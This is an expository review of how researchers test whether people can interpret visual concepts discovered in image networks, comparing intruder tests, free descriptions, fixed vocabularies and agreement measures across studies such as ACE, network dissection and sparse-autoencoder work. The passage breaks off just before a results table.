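# Testing whether people can interpret machine-discovered visual concepts: free descriptions and fixed vocabularies

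## What a discovered concept is and what participants are asked

Concept discovery is the automatic search for recurring visual patterns, either in a collection of images or in the numbers that an image-recognition network computes from those images. The search uses no labels for the patterns. It produces groups of images or pieces of images that the algorithm treats as alike, and each group is a discovered concept. One group may contain car wheels, another sand, and a third may have no common feature that anyone can identify. The algorithm's output doesn't show which group is which, so researchers show members of a group to people and ask about them.

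Researchers mostly want discovered concepts so they can explain what a network relies on. For example, *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) concluded that a widely used image classifier identified police vans by their tyres and the police logo. Such an explanation helps only if the reader can recognise a certain group of image fragments as "tyres".

For example, an algorithm might go through several thousand photographs of birds and return, among other things, a group of small crops, nearly all of which show a bird's head. The group would have a number, say 14, but no name.

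### How a concept arises without a name

Group 14 could have come from clustering. A network turns each crop into a long list of numbers, called its embedding, and similar-looking crops tend to get similar embeddings. A clustering algorithm then groups embeddings that are close together. Ghorbani and colleagues cut photographs into segments at three resolutions to capture textures, parts and whole objects. They then clustered the segments and discarded those far from the rest of their cluster.

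It could also have come from a single unit of the network. Each unit outputs one number for each image, called its activation. If a unit's activation is high for bird heads and low for nearly everything else, the images with activations above some threshold form a group.

Or the designers may have built a concept layer into the network. This is a narrow layer of perhaps twenty units that all information must pass through before the final classification. If nobody supplies names for those units during training, they come to represent whatever visual content helps tell the classes apart. For bird species, that could well include the head.

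The newest of these methods is the sparse autoencoder, a small second network that researchers train on the embeddings of the first. The reason for adding it is that single units often respond to several unrelated things, bird heads and kettle spouts for instance. As Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, set it out, an encoder converts the embedding e of an image patch into a much longer list z in which, ideally, only a few entries differ from zero, and a decoder rebuilds the embedding as a weighted sum:

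e ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here b is a constant and each d is a fixed direction in the embedding space. Each position in the list is one feature, and the patches with a high value at position 14 make up the concept. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and few non-zero entries. Neither criterion involves human judgment, so whether the features match human ideas is an empirical question.

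Chiaburu and colleagues trained autoencoders in 27 combinations of design, network and image collection. All of them reconstructed the embeddings well, accounting for 89 to 99 percent of the variance. The researchers then had a language model describe features from captions of image patches and predict, from the description alone, how strongly each feature would respond to other patches. The average correlation between predicted and actual responses never exceeded 0.43, and it did not vary consistently with the usual technical measures of quality. Poor captions could account for part of the low scores, as the researchers acknowledge, but good reconstruction does not remove the need to check whether a description works.

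Two definitions cover most of these cases. *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning* (Laina, Fong and Vedaldi, 2020) defines a concept as the set of all images x for which a yes-or-no function φ(x) equals 1. For a cluster, φ(x) = 1 when the image belongs to it; for a unit, φ(x) = 1 when the activation passes the threshold. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) keeps the strength of the response and defines a unit as any function that takes an input to the network and returns a single number, which includes neurons, directions and autoencoder features. Participants see a handful of pictures in every case, so they don't notice these differences.

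### What a participant sees

Those pictures are called the display. A group may have thousands of members, so researchers have to choose which ones to show and in what form. Both choices affect what people can say about the group.

Crops show participants only the relevant part of an image, but they can be too small to recognise, which is why Ghorbani and colleagues showed their segments together with the photographs they came from. Whole images are easier to recognise but make it less clear which part the concept refers to. Every photograph behind group 14 also contains a wing and probably a branch, and a participant who sees only whole photographs will reasonably answer "bird". A heat map colours each image according to where the concept responds, so participants can see both the relevant part and its surroundings.

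Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, combined several of these. Their participants saw nine images that strongly activate a feature, a heat map for each, and a synthetic image computed to activate the feature as strongly as possible. Such a display works best when the coloured region is small, because a diffuse heat map leaves the viewer guessing what the coloured areas have in common. Across the six networks studied, those with more concentrated responses also had features that people could locate better (a rank correlation of 0.91) and described more consistently (0.82), though six networks are few for such conclusions.

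Laina and colleagues showed participants ten images drawn at random from each group. Most studies of units and features instead use top-activating images, the ones with the strongest response. These tend to make a concept look more consistent than it is.

### Four kinds of question

The most open-ended approach is to ask participants for a free description. Ghorbani and colleagues asked for one word, while Colin and colleagues asked for a short sentence and a rating from 1 to 5 of how confident the participant felt. A participant can say "head", "beak", "small birds looking left" or something the researchers never thought of. The drawback is that someone must then decide which of these are the same answer.

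A controlled vocabulary avoids that problem. The researchers write a list, say "head, wing, tail, branch", and participants pick from it. The answers are then trivial to count, but participants can't report anything that isn't on the list. If most people see beaks and "beak" is missing, their answers will be split between "head" and whatever else seemed close.

Many such lists end with "none of these", which means the task is no longer strictly a forced choice. In psychophysics, the experimental study of perception, a forced choice requires participants to pick one of the alternatives on every trial, even if they have to guess. The experimenter therefore knows what score guessing would produce, 50 percent correct with two alternatives and 25 percent with four. Cautious and bold participants are also easier to compare, since neither can abstain. With a "none" option, someone who half sees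 heads in a blurry display may answer "head" or "none of these", depending on how sure that person likes to be before committing. The experimenter also can't calculate how often a guesser would choose "none of these".

The none option also covers two different experiences. A participant who sees beaks clearly but finds no word for them on the list ticks the same box as one who sees brown smudges. The none rate, the share of all answers that use this option, therefore depends as much on how well the list fits the concept as on the concept itself. With free description, the equivalent answer, "no common pattern", is less ambiguous because the participant could have written anything.

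Researchers can instead supply a label and ask people to judge it. Oikarinen and colleagues describe this as perhaps the most common way to evaluate a description of a unit. Raters see the unit's top-activating images and say whether the description fits them. To supplement their main experiments, Laina and colleagues had people rate machine-written captions on a five-point scale from "extremely bad" to "excellent", and asked separately whether the caption suited at least one image in the group. Accepting a label is much easier than producing one, so high approval is weaker evidence than it may look. People who would never have come up with "supercilium" may readily agree to it once someone points out the stripe above the bird's eye.

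Finally, participants can judge images without naming anything. In the intruder test used by Ghorbani and colleagues, participants picked the image that did not belong from a set of six. Laina and colleagues showed participants ten images from a group and asked which of two new images belonged to it. Colin and colleagues had participants click on the spot in a new image where they expected the feature to respond. The median score was 86 for the best of the six networks and 71 for the worst, where 50 is chance.

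Sorting tasks don't require participants to put concepts into words, and they can be forced choices with a known chance level. However, people can sometimes score above chance without understanding the concept. Colin and colleagues tested a widely used design in which participants see the images that activate a unit most and least, then decide which of two new images activates it strongly. They replaced the most activating images with ones from the exact middle of the ranking, which carry almost no information about the unit. Participants should have dropped to 50 percent, but they scored 60.0 percent on one network (62 people, 2,480 trials) and 53.6 percent on another (46 people, 1,840 trials). They probably used elimination. If the least activating images show corn, participants can rule out the new image with corn in it without knowing what the unit responds to. An earlier study with this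 design had ranked the first network slightly above the second, 83 percent to 80, but subtracting the two baselines reverses the order.

### Four things "interpretable" can mean

Researchers call a concept interpretable based on any of these answers, but the answers are evidence about different properties: whether the concept's members look alike to people, whether people can name it, whether different people give it the same name, and whether that name is true of what the model responds to. Ghorbani and colleagues make nearly the same distinction in their list of requirements. Coherency means that a concept's examples resemble one another and differ from those of other concepts, while meaningfulness includes different individuals attaching similar meanings to the concept.

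People can see that images resemble each other without being able to name what they share. Suppose group 14 held patches of plumage in which pale flecks always shrink towards one edge in the same way. After seeing ten such patches, most people could probably pick an eleventh out of a pile, but few could name the pattern. Participants would do well in an intruder test on this group and badly in a naming task. Colin and colleagues designed their two tasks with this possibility in mind, noting that a feature can respond in a predictable place and still "defy verbal description".

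Laina and colleagues report a related case in which software lacked the words. They tentatively named two of their clusters "felt material" and "black circle", and thought people would recognise both concepts easily. Their automatic captioning system described the clusters as "tennis ball" and "cup of coffee". It had learned from captions that mostly name objects and rarely mention textures or shapes, so it named the most prominent object.

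People who can name a concept may not all give it the same name. In a study by Colin and colleagues, participants were more confident describing the features of DINOv2, a network that learned from images without labels, than those of any other network, with an average confidence of 3.68 out of 5. Yet their descriptions of DINOv2's features agreed least, with an average similarity of 0.433, against 0.519 for the network with the most agreement. The differences in confidence are small (the lowest average was 3.38), so DINOv2's lead may mean little, but participants evidently did not sense that their descriptions differed. A study that asked only "do you see a concept here?" would have missed this disagreement.

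Unanimity, in turn, does not make a name true. Oikarinen and colleagues give a small example with six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A unit responds to the first three, the pets. A rater who sees only those three will accept "animal" as a description, since it fits every one. The score this yields is what statisticians call recall:

recall = (images that activate the unit and fit the name) / (images that activate the unit) = 3/3 = 1

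But "animal" fits all six pictures, and the unit responds to only half of them. "Pet" and "animal" seem equally good to raters who never see the bear. Group 14 has the same problem with "bird", which fits every crop in the display. Most raters would probably agree on that word, even if the unit does not respond to wings and tails.

One way to test a feature's name is to check whether people who agree on it can predict how the feature responds. Chiaburu and colleagues had 16 people describe two autoencoder features in their own words and then estimate how strongly each feature would respond to further images. Most participants described one as "branches" and the other as "water", as the language model had. Their estimates correlated with the actual responses at 0.51 and 0.63 on average, and for "water" the individual results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.31. The result is preliminary,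 since the study covered only two features and 16 people, and the estimating task has difficulties of its own, but agreeing on a word did not give everyone an equally good grasp of what the feature does.

Researchers can check whether a name is accurate without participants. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, matched autoencoder features to concepts that people had already annotated, and checked the matches by altering particular attributes. They found that giving an autoencoder more features relative to the size of the embedding can weaken this correspondence. Participants are still needed to test whether someone looking at a feature's images would think of the matching name.

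### Putting a number on agreement

Studies that ask for names usually report how much participants agree, and three measures are common. For example, of ten people naming group 14, six might write "head", three "beak" and one "bird".

The modal share is the share of participants who gave the most frequent answer, here 6/10 = 0.6. It is easy to understand, but it doesn't show how the remaining answers are distributed.

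Pairwise agreement also takes the less common answers into account. Ten people form 45 pairs. The six "head" answers give 15 matching pairs and the three "beak" answers give 3, so pairwise agreement is 18/45 = 0.4. If the other four people had all written "beak", the modal share would still be 0.6, but pairwise agreement would rise to 21/45, or 0.47.

Both measures have a weakness when some answers are popular everywhere. If participants write "head" for nearly every group they see, they will match each other a lot without having noticed anything about group 14 in particular. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

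alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The observed disagreement is the share of pairs that differ when both answers concern the same concept. The expected disagreement is the share that differ when one pools all the answers, regardless of concept, and draws pairs from the pool. (This is the version for plain categories with the same number of answers per concept.) Take four participants and two concepts, with two possible outcomes:

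| | Answers for group 14 | Answers for group 15 | Pairwise agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome A | head, head, head, beak | wing, wing, wing, wing | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Outcome B | head, head, head, beak | head, head, head, head | 0.75 | 0 |

Four people form six pairs per concept, so the two concepts give twelve pairs. In both outcomes, three of the twelve pairs differ because one person answered "beak" and the other three answered "head" for the same concept. The observed disagreement is therefore 3/12 = 0.25. The expected disagreement comes from pooling all eight answers, which form 28 pairs. In outcome A, the pool holds three "head", one "beak" and four "wing". Nine pairs match (three of "head" and six of "wing") and 19 differ, so the expected disagreement is 19/28 = 0.68 and alpha is 1 − 0.25/0.68 = 0.63. In outcome B, the pool holds seven "head" and one "beak". Only 7 of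 the 28 pairs differ, so the expected disagreement is 7/28 = 0.25 and alpha is 1 − 0.25/0.25 = 0.

The people in outcome B agree three times out of four, but their answers don't distinguish one group from the other. An alpha of 0 means agreement at the level of chance, which is not quite the "disagreement" that Laina and colleagues take it to indicate, since systematic disagreement gives values below 0. Alpha also needs answers about several concepts. With only one, the pool contains just that concept's answers, so alpha is 0 however large the majority, or undefined if everyone agrees.

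For free descriptions, all three measures require first deciding what counts as a match. "Beak" and "bill" are easy to judge, "head" and "face" are harder, and two answers of "no pattern" may or may not count as agreement. Colin and colleagues avoid this yes-or-no decision by using a language model to convert each description into a list of numbers and averaging the similarity between the lists, so near-synonyms count as partial matches. Their score of 0.519 is therefore on a different scale from a pairwise agreement of 0.519, which would mean that just over half of all pairs gave the same answer.

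## Naming the theme of a network unit: the scene-network study of Zhou and colleagues

*Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, December 2014), an early model for later naming studies, reported what paid workers had written about the individual units of two networks. It included none of these agreement scores. The researchers wanted to know how a network recognises a scene. A network could classify a photograph as a bedroom by relying on textures, on fragments that have no name, or on the bed.

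Both networks used the AlexNet design. One was trained on 2.4 million photographs to recognise 205 kinds of scene, and the other on 1.3 million photographs to recognise 1,000 categories, mostly objects and animals. Nobody had labelled beds or lamps for the scene network, so a unit that responded to beds would represent a discovered concept.

### Three tasks for each unit

A network of this kind processes an image in successive layers of units. The study covered five layers with 96, 256, 384, 384 and 256 units, or 1,376 per network.

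To build the displays, the researchers ran about 200,000 photographs, half of objects and half of scenes, through each network and kept those that activated a unit most. They then made about 5,000 copies of each of these photographs, covering a different small patch in each copy, and recorded how much the activation changed. From these changes they worked out how large an area the unit actually responds to. In the last of the scene network's five layers, this area averaged 72 pixels on a side, although the design would allow 195. The researchers then cut out the region that had activated the unit, so workers saw mostly the lamp and little of the room around it.

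Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, saw the 60 cut-outs with the strongest activation and did three things. They wrote down the common theme, for example "car", "blue" or "vertical lines". They marked the images that did not fit it. Finally, they assigned their theme to one of six groups:

- simple elements and colours
- materials and textures
- regions and surfaces, such as road or grass
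- object parts
- objects
- scenes

In the first task, workers described the images in their own words, because the researchers thought a fixed dictionary might keep them from reporting something interesting. In the third, workers sorted their own descriptions into a fixed set of categories. The categories limit how the researchers can count the answers, but not what workers can report. This is a sensible way to combine the two formats, because the researchers can report that "lamp" and "ceiling light" are both objects without deciding whether they are the same answer.

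The groups overlap, however. In slides about the study, Zhou and colleagues show units labelled "ocean" and "dinner table", both categorized as scenes. Another worker could have put the ocean with road and grass, and the table with objects. The researchers later matched the free descriptions by hand to a second fixed list, the categories of an annotated image collection.

### What the quality checks could catch

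Each display contained three planted negatives, images to which the unit responded very negatively. Workers could not submit their answers until they had marked all three as not fitting. This stops people who click through without looking, but it doesn't show that the theme they wrote down was good, since someone can often spot three odd images without being able to name what the rest share.

The other safeguard was a score that Zhou and colleagues call precision:

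precision = (images the worker accepted as fitting the theme) / (images shown for the unit)

This precision is practically the same fraction as Oikarinen and colleagues' recall, so a broader name can only raise it. Suppose that 36 of a unit's 60 images show dogs, 14 show cats and 10 show neither. A worker who writes "dog" gives the unit a precision of 36/60, or 60 percent. A worker who writes "animal" gives it at least 50/60, or 83 percent. The researchers' plots of unit types included only units with a precision above 75 percent, so this unit would have been included only if the worker had written "animal".

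The paper describes no way for workers to answer that the images had no common theme, so workers shown an incoherent set still had to write something. They could name the largest subgroup and reject the other images, which would lower the precision, or pick a word vague enough to cover nearly all the images, which would raise it. A "no theme" answer would have separated these units from those with a clear theme and a few stray images.

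The paper also doesn't give the number of workers per unit, but three of its authors supplied it later in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017). Three people independently described each unit and stated how confident they were. The unit's label was the most common description if they agreed and the most confident person's description if they didn't. Neither paper reports how often they disagreed, so a reader can't tell which labels the three people agreed on and which came from only one of them. Confidence is also a doubtful tiebreaker, because Colin and colleagues' participants felt most confident about the features they described least consistently.

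### Results by layer

Around 60 percent of the units in each layer passed the 75 percent filter. Of these, more units responded to simple elements and colours in the early layers of both networks, and more responded to objects and scenes in the later layers. As one might expect from their training, the object network had more units that responded to object parts, with a peak around the fourth layer, while the scene network had more for whole objects and scenes.

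The scene network's last layer had 15 units for buildings, nine for people and six for lamps, each for a particular type. The object network had 15 units for dogs and several more for parts of dogs. Zhou and colleagues also used separately annotated images to measure which objects are most useful for telling scenes apart. The number of units for an object had a correlation of 0.84 with its usefulness and 0.54 with how often it appears. This is good evidence that the workers' names captured something real, because arbitrary names would be unlikely to correlate with a measure that the workers had no part in.

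The number of object units is less certain. According to the paper, 115 of the 256 units in the scene network's last layer did not detect objects, which leaves 141 that did. The researchers' slides give 151 for the scene network and 59 for the object network. "Object" also covers more in these counts than in the six groups. The scene network's list includes grass, water and sky, and the object network's includes heads and legs.

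### What the filter does to a claim about interpretability

The 60 percent is the share of units whose chosen label fitted more than three quarters of 60 images, which is not necessarily the share of interpretable units. The slides show a unit labelled "pool table" that has a clear name but falls below the threshold, with a precision of 70 percent. Other units may have passed because someone chose a vague word. The first kind of error makes the share of interpretable units look too low and the second makes it look too high, and the study doesn't show which is larger.

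In MIT News' *Object recognition for free*, Antonio Torralba, a senior author, said that about half the units at the top of the network were tuned to particular objects. He said the others might detect objects badly, or respond to "pieces that we don't know how to name". A worker who saw such a piece clearly would have had trouble with the first task, and would look the same in the results as a worker who saw nothing.

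A re-check of the scene network's labels shows how much the percentage depends on what raters are asked. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) showed new raters 15 highlighted images per unit with the 2014 description, and asked whether the description fitted most of the images. A second group then judged the descriptions that the first group had accepted.

| Layer | Descriptions accepted | Share of units | Second group's approval |
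|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 59% | 82% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 49% | 76% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 64% | 83% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 67% | 82% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 76% | 91% |

The original figures were roughly 60 percent for every layer, but the new ones range from 49 to 76 percent. One would expect higher figures the second time, because the new raters only had to accept a description and saw the 15 strongest images, while the original workers saw 60. The second layer's figure is nevertheless lower than before, perhaps because textures are hard to put into words. Zhou, Bau and colleagues report that in the first layer, the new raters approved 92 percent of the descriptions of colours but only 68 percent of the descriptions of textures.

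Asking several people about every unit becomes impractical for larger networks, and the same line of research soon used software to name units instead. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) used a segmentation model, which marks where things are in an image, to compare each unit with 1,825 concepts. Such a method gives a low score to a unit that responds to something missing from the list, even if people would name it immediately.

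### The same kind of network with synthesised images

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) reached a much more sceptical conclusion in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*. They used AlexNet trained on the object categories, and in the main task they showed people generated pictures instead of photographs. For each unit, participants saw a ten-by-ten grid of 100 pictures, which an image generator had produced to activate the unit strongly while looking as realistic and varied as possible.

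The experiment covered 3,299 units: all 256 in the last convolutional layer (the fifth layer of the 2014 study), 2,048 in the layer after it, and 995 of the 1,000 output units. Each output unit stands for one category the network learned from labels, such as eggnog. Five or six paid volunteers judged each grid. They first said whether the pictures had an everyday object, animal or place in common. If so, they named it in simple terms, such as "fish" rather than "goldfish".

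Participants could therefore answer "no", an option the 2014 paper doesn't mention. This answer covered grids with no pattern and also grids that shared only a colour, shape or texture, which participants learned to reject during training. A unit for vertical lines would count as a success in the 2014 study and as a failure here.

| Units | "Yes" answers | Units with at least 80% "yes" | Agreement on the name |
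|---|---|---|---|
| Last convolutional layer | 21.7% | 4.3% | 89.5% |
| Following layer | 21.0% | 3.1% | 80.4% |
| Output | 71.2% | 59.3% | 96.5% |

The last column covers only the units in the column before it, about 11 units for the last convolutional layer. The researchers also matched answers generously, counting "beer", "glass" and "drink" as the same answer, and "green peppers" and "apples" as the same answer.

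Gale and colleagues concluded that such networks do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers, the layers before the output. They based this on the naming task and on a critique of the precision score. Instead of using workers' labels, they calculated how many of a unit's top 60 photographs belonged to a single one of the network's training categories. For one unit, 59 of the 60 showed monarch butterflies. But those 59 were only about 5 percent of the 1,241 monarch photographs in the full collection, and 72 monarch photographs did not activate the unit at all. When the researchers lowered the threshold to the point that best separated monarchs from other images, more than 99 percent of the photographs above it showed something else.

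The first of these figures is a serious objection to calling the unit a monarch detector based on its top images. The 99 percent figure sounds worse than it is, because only about one in 580 photographs showed a monarch. Even if a unit responded to every monarch and to just 1 percent of the other images, about 85 percent of its responses would be false alarms. Gale and colleagues acknowledge that how selective a unit must be to be called an "object detector" is partly a matter of terminology.

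### How much the display explains

The 4.3 percent figure is more fairly compared with the 59 object units that Zhou and colleagues counted in the last layer of their object network, because the 60 percent figure includes colours and textures and would exaggerate the conflict. Those 59 units are 23 percent of the layer's 256, and both figures come from the same layer of networks with the same design and training categories. The share that Zhou and colleagues found is still more than five times as large.

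The way the units were displayed accounts for some of the gap between 4.3 and 23 percent. Each output unit stands for a known category, yet only 59.3 percent of them reached the 80 percent mark. When people did recognise something in an output unit's pictures, it matched the right category 95.4 percent of the time, so the main problem was that the pictures often failed to show the object. If they failed equally often for the last convolutional layer, the corrected figure would be 4.3/0.593, or about 7 percent. That is still far below 23 percent, although the generator may well do worse on hidden units, which often respond to only part of an image.

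Photographs can mislead in the other direction. A unit that responds to any bright round shape may have lamps in most of its top 60 cut-outs, because photographs of rooms contain few other bright round things, and workers will write "lamp". A synthesised image need not include the rest of the lamp. The photographs show what the unit usually picks out, while the synthesised images come closer to showing what activates it. A person could correctly name one without recognising the other.

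The rule for combining answers probably matters as much as the display. On average, 21.7 percent of the answers for the last convolutional layer were "yes", close to the 23 percent from the earlier study. The figure falls to 4.3 percent only when at least four of five participants, or five of six, must say yes to the same unit. The 2014 labels never required such agreement, since one confident worker could decide them. The two percentages may be close by coincidence, given that the earlier count includes heads and legs. To separate the effects of the display and the rule, researchers would have to show both kinds of display for the same units, with the same question and agreement rule, and neither team did so.

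## One word per concept: the ACE study of clustered image segments

In both AlexNet studies, participants first had to find a theme in the images for one unit. Ghorbani and colleagues asked participants about clusters of image segments instead, and their first test required no words. Their method, ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanation), searches one class at a time, so it finds one set of concepts for police vans and another for zebras.

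### From photographs to clusters

The researchers applied ACE to Inception-V3, a network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet collection. They picked 100 categories at random and took 50 photographs of each. For each category, ACE then does the following:

1. It divides every photograph into 15, 50 and 80 segments by grouping neighbouring pixels that look alike.
2. It resizes each segment to the input size of the network, fills the space around it with grey, and records the activations in one of the later layers.
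3. It sorts the segments into 25 clusters according to the distance between their activations.
4. It keeps the 40 segments closest to the centre of each cluster and discards the rest.
5. It drops clusters that are small or come from only a few photographs, such as the grass in a single picture.

Fifty photographs yield 50 × 145 = 7,250 segments, and the fourth step keeps at most 25 × 40 = 1,000 of them, so ACE discards at least 86 percent before anyone sees a cluster. This makes the clusters tidier but leaves the most typical segments, much like the top-activating images of a unit. In *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues (2025) object that ACE does not account for the information lost this way. They also criticise the second step because resizing hides how large each segment was in its photograph and the grey filling adds noise.

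Finally, ACE ranks the clusters by how much they influence the classification. Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledge that a few clusters were meaningless or mixed, but say none of these were among the five most important for a class. The 100 classes could produce up to 2,500 clusters, and each of the two experiments with people covered 15. The researchers don't say how they picked them, so a typical cluster may do worse than the ones tested.

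### Finding the image that doesn't belong

The intruder test comes from research on topic models, programs that find recurring themes in large collections of text. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) showed people the five most probable words of a topic together with one intruder. Almost everyone can spot "apple" among five animals, but people can only guess when the five words have nothing in common. The researchers chose intruders that were improbable in that topic but probable in another, so that people couldn't spot them just because they were rare.

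Ghorbani and colleagues did the same with images. Thirty participants each answered 34 questions, the first four for practice, by picking the one image out of six that didn't belong. Fifteen of the remaining questions used concepts that ACE had discovered, and the other 15 used concepts that people had labelled by hand in the image collection used in *Network Dissection*.

Participants got an average of 14.9 out of 15 questions right for the discovered concepts (99 percent) and 14.6 for the hand-labelled ones (97 percent). Guessing would give 2.5. The 30 participants gave 450 answers for each kind of concept, so these averages correspond to about three mistakes for the discovered concepts and twelve for the hand-labelled ones. This difference of nine answers doesn't show that the discovered concepts were more coherent, because almost everyone got almost everything right and the test was too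 easy to rank the two kinds.

Some intruders are easier to spot than others. Among five pictures of van tyres, a patch of zebra skin is easy to notice, but a round headlight from the same van takes more care. Ghorbani and colleagues describe the intruder only as "conceptually different from the rest" and don't state a rule for choosing between easy and hard ones.

Participants can also answer correctly without finding the intended theme. *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025) describes a later test with five images. In one example, the intruder is both the only bird and the only animal with a black coat, so participants can pick it for either reason.

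### Choosing a set and giving it a name

The second experiment had 19 questions, again with four for practice, and 30 participants. Each question had two sets of images. One contained four segments from the same concept, together with the photographs they came from, and the other contained four random segments from photographs of the same class. Participants chose the more meaningful set and then described it in one word.

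Participants chose the concept 95.6 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. Ghorbani and colleagues call this a baseline test of meaningfulness, but it mainly tests coherence again. Four random segments of police van photographs might show a window, sky, a kerb and a sleeve. A participant can choose four matching grey patches over these without knowing what the patches are. Laina and colleagues later made a similar choice harder by using wrong images that resembled the right ones.

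The one-word descriptions are better evidence of meaning. On average, 56 percent of participants used the most frequent word or one of its synonyms, and 77 percent of the descriptions were one of the two most frequent words. The caption of the questionnaire figure gives 55 percent for the first number. One percentage point is four or five of the 450 answers, so a single decision about whether two words are synonyms could explain the difference.

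Participants described whichever set they had chosen, so about 20 of the 450 descriptions must refer to random segments. Ghorbani and colleagues don't say whether they counted these, but so few would hardly change the averages.

The 77 percent figure is harder to interpret. In the published reviews of the paper by Ghorbani and colleagues, one reviewer wrote that the figure's meaning across the experiment was unclear and suggested a similarity score, but the final version keeps the percentage and has no such score. The two most frequent words seem more likely to be two groups of synonyms, with "human" and "person" counted as one word, since the 56 percent also includes synonyms. If synonyms were counted separately, "human" and "person" could themselves be the two most frequent words, and the 77 percent would mean something quite different.

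On that reading, a question with average results would have 17 of 30 people in the largest group, six in the second and seven outside both. If those seven all wrote something different, 151 of the 435 possible pairs of participants would match (136 in the largest group and 15 in the second), a pairwise agreement of 0.35. So even if 56 percent of participants gave the same answer, two participants chosen at random could still give different answers about two times out of three.

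### Are "person" and "face" the same answer?

The measured agreement depends heavily on which words are merged, as the example in the questionnaire figure shows. Nineteen participants wrote "human" or "person", and eight wrote "face" or "head", which leaves three others if all 30 described this set. Ghorbani and colleagues merged the words within each pair but kept the two pairs separate.

They don't report the counts for individual words. The first row of the table below therefore assumes an almost even split of ten "human", nine "person", four "face" and four "head". All three rows assume that the remaining three people each wrote something different.

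| Which answers match | Largest group | Modal share | Pairwise agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only identical words | 10 of 30 | 33% | 0.21 |
| Synonyms, as in the study | 19 of 30 | 63% | 0.46 |
| Synonyms, and "person" with "face" | 27 of 30 | 90% | 0.81 |

The participants are the same in every row, but their answers could be called weak agreement or near-unanimity, depending on who decides which words match. Ghorbani and colleagues mention neither independent judges nor a list of synonyms, so they presumably merged the words themselves after seeing the answers. Reporting the share for identical words as well would have shown how much of the 56 percent came from merging.

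"Person" and "face" could arguably count as one answer. All 27 people noticed a human being in the same images, and they may have differed only in how specific they thought the answer should be. Their instructions didn't cover this, whereas Gale and colleagues' participants knew to write "fish" rather than "goldfish".

The case for keeping "person" and "face" separate is stronger than the case for merging them. Someone who thinks the concept is "person" will expect it to include hands and legs, but someone who thinks it is "face" won't. ACE also uses three resolutions to separate parts from whole objects, and merging the two answers would have erased that distinction.

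The distinction also affects what a reader learns from the explanation. ACE ranked the players' jerseys as the most important concept for basketball photographs, ahead of the ball. The researchers inspected 50 training photographs of basketball and found a jersey in 48. A participant who named that cluster "player" would have described the images reasonably but missed the importance of the jersey.

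Separating the two groups doesn't show which one is right. If the cluster contains only heads, the minority of eight gave the more accurate name, and the modal share favors the vaguer one. The researchers could have tested this by showing participants a hand from the same photographs and asking whether it belonged in the cluster.

*Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition* (2023) later followed the ACE design, also with 30 participants, but avoided merging by asking people whether they accepted labels that others had written. Agreement exceeded 91 percent on every question, and was lowest for concepts from dog breeds, where people disagreed about which animal they saw. This doesn't show that the concepts were clearer than ACE's, because most people who write "face" would probably also accept "person" for the same images. The example above could therefore score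 close to 100 percent under this rule.

### What the single word and the photograph do to the answers

A one-word limit makes answers easier to count because it removes most of the ways they could differ. It also removes detail that some concepts need, as in "police logo" and "car window". A participant who sees black and white stripes has to choose between "stripes", which omits the colours, and "zebra", which names an animal that the segment may not show.

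A one-word limit loses the most information when two concepts differ only in a quality. For one class, ACE returned separate clusters of wavy, calm and shiny ocean surface. Ghorbani and colleagues treat them as possible duplicates and leave open whether the network represents them differently. Thirty people limited to one word might write "ocean" or "water" for all three. Agreement would then be high for each cluster, but the names would not distinguish them. Krippendorff's alpha would reveal this if the three clusters were in the same questionnaire, but the modal share would not.

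The photographs next to the segments make small segments recognisable, but they also show participants which class they are looking at. Participants who can't make sense of the segments can then name the main object instead, and since all four photographs show that object, they will tend to choose the same word. Ghorbani and colleagues give "bike, wheel, motorbike" as an example of the answers to one question. "Wheel" describes a part, but "motorbike" could describe either the segments or the photographs around them.

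The researchers could have run a control by asking other participants to name the four random segments of the same class that every question already included. If 40 percent had agreed on a word for random pieces of a motorbike, the 56 percent for real concepts would look much less impressive. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much of the agreement comes from the concept.

When ACE formed the clusters, the network processed each segment resized and on a grey background, without the rest of the photograph. A participant who recognises a dark patch as asphalt because a van is standing on it is relying on information that was not used to group the patches.

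### Intruders from the same class

ACE's intruder results look less impressive next to a test with deliberately similar intruders. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2023), in *CRAFT*, present a method that also finds concepts within one class but works with rectangular crops instead of segments. It arranges the network's activations in a matrix A, with one row per crop, and approximates the matrix as

A ≈ UWᵀ

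Each column of W is a concept, and each row of U lists how much of each concept a crop contains. Neither matrix can have negative entries. A crop can contain several concepts in different amounts, whereas an ACE segment belongs to exactly one cluster. For the class "chain saw", the researchers interpreted the concepts as the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk.

CRAFT can also split a concept that is hard to understand into sub-concepts. It takes the 10 percent of crops that contain the most of the concept and repeats the procedure on them in an earlier layer of the network.

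Fel and colleagues tested both levels with 73 unpaid volunteers. Thirty-six worked in machine learning and came from the researchers' own laboratory or company, and the other 37 had no such background. Each volunteer saw 15 sets of five crops for concepts and 15 for sub-concepts, and looked for the crop in each set that came from a different concept of the same class. For example, a set might include a piece of tree trunk among saw blades.

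Since guessing succeeds one time in six with ACE's sets and one time in five with CRAFT's, the last column below adjusts for it:

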